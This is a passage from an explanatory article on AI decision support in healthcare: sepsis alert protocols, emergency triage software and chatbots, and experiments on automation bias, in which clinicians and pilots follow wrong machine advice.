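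The two cases went wrong for different reasons. Beebe's patient did not have sepsis, so a more accurate model might have spared him the test. Hart's patient may well have had it. The protocol endangered her by prescribing the same treatment for every flagged patient, a problem that better predictions would not have fixed.

It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has campaigned against these tools, and it asked for nurses' opinions without checking whether they or the algorithm were right. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, worries instead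 that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

### How a protocol turns advice into a decision

Formally, a sepsis alert only advises staff by putting a warning on a screen. But if the protocol requires a blood test for a flagged patient, and the nurse needs permission to skip it, the test goes ahead unless someone intervenes. In that case the software decides on the test and the nurse carries it out. The hospital has in effect replaced approval (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) with a veto (level 6), held by someone who may not be in the room. The same software could remain advisory on another ward with a different protocol.

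The effort each choice takes also matters. Suppose drawing blood takes a nurse five minutes and getting a doctor's permission to skip it takes twenty. She then saves fifteen minutes by obeying the alert, even if she is certain it is wrong. If she also expects to be blamed for a wrong refusal but not for a needless test, she has reason to obey almost every alert, regardless of her own assessment of the patient. Requiring a written reason for refusing can have the same effect if writing it takes longer than the test, but it leaves a record the hospital can use to find bad alerts.

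Hospitals have good reasons for such rules. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians promptly evaluated alerts on 2,463 patients who had sepsis and later received a substantial course of antibiotics. They dismissed 712 of the alerts (29%). Some of the patients whose alerts were dismissed might have been treated sooner if dismissal had required a second opinion. A rule that lets anyone ignore any alert would help Beebe's patient but put patients like these at risk of delayed treatment.

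A better protocol could require a nurse to examine every flagged patient and repeat the vital signs, which does little harm if the alert is false but does take staff time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues have to check every alert from a central monitoring team, that about half are false, and that the checks take them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (Kaiser says it rigorously tests its tools and that care teams make the decisions.) Fluids and antibiotics need a higher threshold, and a clinician who has seen the patient should order them. If a nurse objects, the treatment could wait for a doctor to come to the bedside within a fixed time, so that a review like the one Hart's patient got would not depend on a physician overhearing.

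A hospital can look at what happens after false alerts to check whether its staff really have the power to refuse them. If seven out of eight flagged patients do not have sepsis and nurses still draw blood from nearly all of them, the alert in practice determines who is tested.

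## Urgency ratings in emergency departments and in patient chatbots

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse rates how urgently they need to be seen, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis. Nurses have three to five minutes to do this, using the patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Software can now recommend a rating to the nurse. Chatbots give similar advice to people at home, with no nurse involved.

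### The Emergency Severity Index

Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, describes as a scale from 1 to 5 that directs care to the patients with the highest need. Level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse works through up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the rating is level 1.
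2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the rating is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
4. If the answer is two or more, are the vital signs in a danger zone? If so, the nurse considers raising the patient to level 2.

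For the third question, the nurse predicts what a doctor will order. This is easy for a twisted ankle, which probably needs only an X-ray (level 4). A man with stomach pain probably needs blood tests and a scan (level 3), unless the nurse suspects a leaking artery and rates him high-risk (level 2). The scale does not specify how probable a leaking artery must be for level 2, so each nurse applies their own threshold. That threshold implies a value of R, the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm.

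Nurses and doctors mostly agree on the ratings. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* compared their ratings of 400 cases and found a weighted kappa of 0.701. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The nurses and doctors differed significantly in how they used level 2, which relies most on a sense of risk, and level 5, which means the rater expects the patient to need no tests.

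### Software that recommends a level to the nurse

TriageGO recommends one of five urgency levels while the nurse is assessing the patient. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the tool's economic effects at several US sites. Three of the eight authors work for Danaher Diagnostics and have a commercial interest in the result.

According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probability of three outcomes, rather than going through the ESI's questions. The first outcome is critical care, meaning death in hospital or a move to intensive care. The second is emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next, and the third is admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery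 passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts about the patient led to it, and can choose a different level.

Surgery, intensive care and admission are easy to find in hospital records, but they are not the same as urgency. A woman with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same evening without any of them because a nurse treated her as urgent and gave her adrenaline at once. A model that learns from many records like hers could rate such patients too low, and the nurse would have to notice the error.

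The opposite can happen with a frail man who has a stable fracture and cannot look after himself at home. He will almost certainly be admitted, but he may be able to wait. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that, in a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, a model predicted admission so well that adding the judgement of more than 500 triage nurses brought no significant improvement. Such predictions help a hospital find beds earlier, but the result does not show whether nurses' judgement improves decisions about who should be seen first.

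TriageGO's influence on nurses is also hard to measure in ordinary use. Because the recommendation appears before the nurse has settled on a level, high agreement could mean that nurses follow the software or that they would have chosen the same level anyway. The Swedish ambulance trial could distinguish between these explanations because its software hid the ranking in nearly half the situations.

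### Good discrimination and better care

Ashour (2026) meta-analysed 27 studies of digital triage tools. Four of them tested how well AI-assisted triage identified adults who would need critical care or deteriorate. Their pooled AUC, the measure of ranking used for the sepsis models, was 0.874. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models had an AUC 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative.

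Ashour warns that such figures do not establish that the software is better at the thresholds hospitals use, that patients do better or that a tool is ready for use. For example, a hospital might put everyone with at least a 10% risk of critical care in level 2. If its software gives three patients risks of 16%, 12% and 4%, the first two go into level 2. If the same software at another hospital gives the same three patients risks of 8%, 6% and 2%, their order and the AUC are unchanged, but nobody meets the 10% threshold for level 2. Many of the studies did not report whether predicted risks matched what happened to patients, a check that would reveal this problem.

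Ashour also modelled the possible effects of AI-assisted triage on 10,000 emergency visits, using assumed thresholds and rates of illness. In these projections, staff would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses but rate 45 to 120 more patients as urgent when they were not. If the low figures are paired with each other, and the high figures likewise, there would be three or four extra false alarms for each extra case found. By the threshold rule, that is worthwhile if missing a critical illness is more than about four times worse than rating a patient too high. Most people would accept this, although in a full department each false alarm also makes another patient wait longer. Nobody has observed the projected effects in a hospital.

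### Why a diagnosis is not an urgency rating

On 30 April 2026, *Science* published a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues in which a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed real emergency patients. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers gave the model and two doctors the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They graded the diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

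The gap was widest at triage, when the record held only vital signs, basic details and a nurse's note. According to the medical news service epocrates, reviewers who did not know who had made each diagnosis found the model correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42) for the doctors. With fuller records, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. Both the model and the doctors worked from text alone, so the study does not show how the model compares with a doctor who can see the patient.

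The task was to name the disease, although several news reports described it as a test of triage. A nurse who is sure that a patient has a broken wrist can safely let them wait, but a man who is grey, sweating and clutching his chest has to be seen at once, even if nobody yet knows why. Urgency can also differ between two people with the same diagnosis. Someone with asthma who can talk normally is in much less danger than someone with asthma who can't finish a sentence.

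In the study's best-known case, a patient came in with a blood clot in the lungs, and the doctors thought the medication was not working. The model correctly identified lupus, a disease of the immune system, as the underlying problem. This diagnosis could change the treatment a great deal, but it would hardly change the patient's place in the queue, because a clot in the lungs is urgent whatever caused it.

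A diagnostic score also treats all wrong answers alike. Mistaking one kind of heart emergency for another may make no difference to how soon a patient is seen, whereas mistaking a heart attack for indigestion could be fatal. Brodeur warns in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model may get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that put the patient at risk. The *Science* paper calls for clinical trials.

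In an earlier study of ranking, UCSF researchers gave a language model 10,000 pairs of emergency visits with different ESI levels and asked which patient was more urgent. The model did about as well as a physician, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024). The test was easier than ranking patients in a real waiting room, though. The pairs were spread evenly over the ten possible combinations of two levels, only four of which are adjacent, such as 2 and 3, so the patients in about 6,000 pairs were at least two levels apart. The model also read histories from physicians' notes, which a triage nurse would not have.

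### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

A nurse can correct the software's rating in a hospital, but a person at home with a chatbot doesn't have that check, so one approach is to restrict the chatbot to rules that doctors have already approved. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot from the University of California, San Diego that uses 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family medical guide. Each flowchart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as resting at home, seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department.

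The chatbot first asks for the patient's age, sex and main concern. It compares these with descriptions of all the flowcharts, shortlists the ten closest matches and uses a language model to pick one. A second component then classifies the patient's answer to each question as yes, no or neither. If the patient is unsure or changes the subject, the chatbot stays on the same question. A third component puts the questions and advice into friendly language.

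The researchers tested the two main steps separately, using text written by language models instead of patients. The chatbot chose the correct flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements and handled 99.10% of 37,200 answers acceptably. It handled even uncertain answers like "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible" well, mostly by asking again.

Those two figures show that the chatbot's judgement lies mainly in choosing a flowchart, which it usually does from a sentence or two. Once it has a flowchart, its work is close to executing, since doctors have already settled which questions to ask and what follows from each answer. One common cause of wrong choices was an opening statement that mentioned related symptoms together. Someone with chest pain and shortness of breath fits two flowcharts, and neither contains a rule for choosing between them.

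If the chatbot asks five questions and its errors are independent, it has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.991⁵) of mishandling at least one answer. It has about a 15% chance of starting on the wrong flowchart, and it may then follow every step perfectly and still give advice meant for a different problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot cannot yet detect or recover from such a mistake. A nurse who had begun by asking about stomach pain would change course on hearing that the pain had spread to the patient's arm.

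Choosing the wrong flowchart is not always dangerous, because two flowcharts may lead to the same advice. The study, which involved no real patients, measured whether the chatbot picked the intended flowchart, not how often patients would have received the wrong advice. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from about 80% to 91% depending on which language model had written the opening statements. The researchers suspect that vaguer statements were harder to match, and frightened people may well give even vaguer ones.

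Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients the three closest flowcharts as well as the chatbot's choice. The correct flowchart was among the top three 95.29% of the time. This would leave fewer people without a route to the right advice, but patients would then have to choose, and those who need the chatbot may not be able to tell whether their breathlessness comes from the heart or the lungs. A clearer advantage of the design is that a clinician can review a conversation and see whether the chatbot chose the wrong flowchart or misread an answer. The study was published in *Nature Health* in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

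### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct urgency for each. The researchers presented each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, and collected 960 responses.

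Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* gives the accuracy at each level. The actions in the table come from the researchers' scale.

| Level | Recommended action | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent | Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| Routine | See a doctor in the next few weeks | 93% |
| Urgent | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| Emergency | Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% |

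The chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. Its errors with non-urgent patients were milder. It told 64% of them to take a step such as booking an appointment when they only needed rest, but it sent none of them to the emergency department (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

Recommendations also shifted towards less urgent care when someone in the scenario played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect. If, for illustration, the chance of a less urgent recommendation were 5% without such a remark, it would be about 38% with one. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. In the suicide scenarios, a message pointing to a crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

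OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and was misleading about real performance. The company told Medical Economics that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people had access so far and that the company was still working on safety before a wider release.

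### What a retest found

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later examined how much the test's format affected the result, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that the original prompts required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and forbade it from asking questions. They also found that only four of the 60 scenarios had "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. Two described the same asthma attack, with and without measurements such as vital signs, and the other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin.

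The headline under-triage rate of 51.6% comes from 64 responses (four scenarios in 16 versions each), 33 of which rated the urgency too low. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the two asthma scenarios in 28 of 32 responses (88%), but the two ketoacidosis scenarios in only 5 of 32 (16%). The overall rate doesn't describe either condition and is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

Doctors also disagree about an asthma scenario in which, Ramaswamy says, the chatbot recognised early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. The physician who audited the retest did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. This objection does not settle the matter, because it came from a single physician who co-authored the retest, whereas three physicians working from guidelines produced the original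 ratings.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 scenarios through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 scenarios | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
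| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The share of emergencies that were under-triaged ranged from about one in six to one in two, although the medical facts stayed the same. Much of this came from converting written advice into a letter rating. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models' typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers, and they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as under-triage.

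The effect can also go the other way. In a separate test with a different asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This partly supports OpenAI's objection, because the format clearly matters and nobody should quote 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the retest did not include ChatGPT Health, and the six models it did include under-triaged the asthma case without measurements in most runs, regardless of format. The models also generated a new answer for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

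A longer conversation might help, since the chatbot could ask for the missing blood sugar reading, but it also requires more of the patient. In a study by Bean and colleagues, also in *Nature Medicine*, members of the public used language models to assess symptoms. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, they gave incomplete information, sometimes misunderstood the replies and did not always act on correct advice. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is sound advice for someone who owns a meter and will use it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receives scripted answers. This would show whether it asks the right questions, but not whether a real patient answers correctly and then goes to hospital.

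Chatbots' confidence ratings offer little protection against under-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and asked each for a confidence rating. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A rule that lets software choose only when its confidence is high, like the one considered for the Swedish ambulances, would have allowed all 23 errors.

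Developers can also reduce under-triage by accepting more over-triage. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of caution in a tool meant for physicians. A physician can discount an exaggerated warning after examining the patient, but a member of the public who gets one may spend a night in a crowded emergency department. The best balance between under-triage and over-triage may therefore differ for physicians and the public.

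### AI triage in the NHS

ChatGPT Health's first release did not cover the United Kingdom, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. The National Health Service (NHS) has its own digital triage, in which patients fill in their general practice's online forms or use NHS 111 online, the web version of the NHS advice line for urgent problems. Staff use the information to decide how soon and where to see them.

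Some parts of the NHS already use AI for triage. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* says that little is known about how they use it, how well it works or for whom. RAND Europe and the University of Oxford are carrying out a rapid evaluation, mainly in general practice and other primary care. They are examining which products are in use, whether the tools make access to care less equal, and how AI triage could fit into the NHS App, which patients across England already use to access health services.

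The evaluation also covers what monitoring would help the NHS decide whether to keep using a tool. The NHS would need to follow up patients whom the software had rated as routine and find out how many needed emergency care in the next few days. Counting completed forms or checking whether telephone queues had become shorter would not be enough.

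## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong machine advice

A person who can reject a machine's advice protects the patient only if they notice when the advice is wrong. This is hard to study in ordinary practice because it can take weeks to find out which advice was wrong, so researchers have planted errors and counted how many people caught them. Some of the earliest such experiments used simulated flights.

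### Missed events and false instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Occasionally a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and the student had to press the correct button.

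Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but told them the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Failing to react to an unannounced event counted as an omission error, and obeying a false instruction counted as a commission error.

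The table gives the average number of correct responses per student. For the unannounced events, any response counted. The bottom-right figure, in the "false instruction" row, is the total minus the other rows.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| False instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
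| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid obeyed 3.9 of the six false instructions on average. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, giving about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where it failed. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

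The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging its instructions to be right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its false instructions, so excessive trust in the aid does not explain their errors.

The article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A student who never glanced at the gauge needs a reason to look, but displaying the gauge more prominently will not help a student who saw it and believed the aid instead.

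### Does accountability make people check?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to have to justify their performance. Students again used an imperfect aid on simulated flights. Some were held accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or how well they tracked the target. The rest were not accountable for anything.

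Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce errors in this way. Skitka and her colleagues attributed the omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and the commission errors partly to failing to consider the other instruments and partly to believing that the aid's judgement was better. Both weak and strong automation bias therefore seem to have contributed.

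What people are held accountable for therefore matters a great deal. A hospital that judges its triage nurses by minutes spent per patient makes them accountable for speed, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that this will make them check the software more carefully.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in flight scenarios and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When they reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots, in which those who felt accountable made fewer errors.

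This second finding does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Experimenters cannot randomly assign that feeling, and a careful pilot may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experimenters' instructions may have had so little effect because pilots already expect to answer for mistakes, so answering to a researcher adds little. If so, the same may be true of doctors and nurses, who can lose their licences. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason for hospitals to be cautious about assuming that the student results apply to their staff.

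In his master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. He points out that in past accountability research the experimenter was present as an authority figure. A nurse on a night shift works without an experimenter present. He also notes that most experiments were short, so nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts.

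Wilkins then ran his own experiment, in which 40 people played a simulation game alongside an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. It is therefore not clear that accountability caused the differences in play.

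Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people, which found the greatest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would have to answer to an unknown audience. A lawsuit that begins two years after a death cannot improve the decision that led to it, although the fear of one might affect other decisions. A known audience can also make decisions worse, as when a nurse expects blame only for rejecting a sepsis alert.

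### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that runs from a normal result to a strong suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

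| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see little difference between a beginner and an expert. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

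Dratsch and colleagues made the simulated system wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms so that every reader would see enough errors to measure their effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wrong suggestion can pull readers towards a wrong rating, but it does not show how many patients a real system would harm. If the most experienced readers kept the same accuracy on cases with correct suggestions and on cases with wrong ones, they would rate 71% of mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30% of the time and 80% with one that was wrong 5% of the time.

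That calculation may be too optimistic, because readers who rarely see an error may stop looking for them, whereas 12 errors in 40 give an attentive reader a good chance to become suspicious. It may also be too pessimistic, because a real system probably makes many of its errors on difficult images that the reader would also have got wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the study cannot show how many of their errors the suggestions caused.

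The scale also matters because some errors on it don't change the patient's care. It has separate categories for a normal breast and for a harmless finding, and a reader who confuses the two would still send the woman home.

Omission errors occur in radiology too. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Such a reader has to find the cancer without a prompt, much like a student whose aid gave none.

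### Biased models and wrong chatbot advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model. 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example by attributing the illness to pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so in principle a doctor could notice when it had relied on something irrelevant.

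Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received correct advice from a language model on six cases. The other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians scored 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. If all the loss came from the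 three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 23 percentage points.

This trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

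### Does the form of an explanation matter?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's own errors in place.

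The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when the model was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first covers cases in which the model's explanation was correct, and the second those in which it was also wrong.

| Form of advice | Model correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0%, 30.6% |
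| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranked list led radiologists to settle on a diagnosis too early, although doctors routinely list several possibilities to avoid doing so. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, most radiologists gave it as their answer. Perhaps the list made the alternatives look as though they had already been considered and rejected.

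Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step arguments help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The results for wrong diagnoses give little support for this, because radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis about as often with a step-by-step argument (30.4%) as without one (25.0% or 30.6%). Some of the advantage of step-by-step arguments may come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it produced them.

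The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. Each format gave a wrong diagnosis in only four to seven of the 20 cases, too few to settle the question.

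### Doctors who did not copy the machine

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same conclusion without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could test for this because their software produced suggestions even when doctors could not see them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose.

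When the software's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore attribute to the software many errors that doctors make without it. The 17-point difference could still be important, but the study was too small to rule out chance (P = .09).

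The assistant also had some benefit, as doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. One author works for the company that makes the software, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

A trial with real patients found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the specialist then read its report, which suggested diagnoses and tests. Copying should have made the specialists' notes on these patients look different from their notes on other patients, but a program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing.

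Several features of the study limit what this result shows. To prevent copying, the researchers had the specialists view the report on the patient's phone, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Many of their notes were blank. Where there was something to compare, the chatbot and the specialist usually agreed. They disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the assessment.

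Nobody planted errors in this trial either. If the chatbot had suggested a wrong diagnosis for 5% of patients and specialists had adopted half of those, only one note in 40 would have been affected, and a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily have missed that. The trial is good evidence that the specialists did not generally defer to the chatbot, but it shows little about what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

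Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice, just as dispatchers in Copenhagen sometimes failed to benefit from correct alerts. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Any remedy for automation bias could make doctors benefit even less from good advice.

### Which remedies work?

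A remedy has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject too much correct advice. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a new procedure leads doctors to reject an extra 20% of the wrong advice and an extra 5% of the correct advice. They avoid 20 errors but may introduce 45 new ones. Patients are worse off unless the avoided errors are more than twice as harmful as the new ones.

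Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the advice is a popular proposal. Sánchez includes it in his description of well-calibrated reliance, which he presents as a framework, not a finding. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. This is consistent with people becoming attached to their first answer. Contrary to a common objection, the procedure did not take longer, but the study does not show that it helps people tell good advice from bad.

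In the Swedish ambulance trial, showing dispatchers the software's confidence did not help. They followed low-confidence suggestions almost as often as high-confidence ones. Confidence levels might be more useful if a low one changed the procedure, for example by hiding the suggestion until the dispatcher had chosen, but the trial did not test this.

In a second flight experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants made fewer commission errors but not fewer omission errors. It is easier to remember to check an instruction than to keep looking for events that nobody has announced. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be aware of automation bias, but this result suggests that awareness helps against only one of its two forms.

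In the same experiment, pairs made just as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. A second person is therefore not a reliable safeguard if both rely on the same machine, or on the same faulty order, as in San Francisco.

Explanations have not done much better. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that they help only under specific conditions, especially when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the result. GPT-4's step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words, three times as many as its bare answers. A radiologist who can read the scan faster than the argument has little reason to read the argument, unless it mentions something they can quickly check on the scan.

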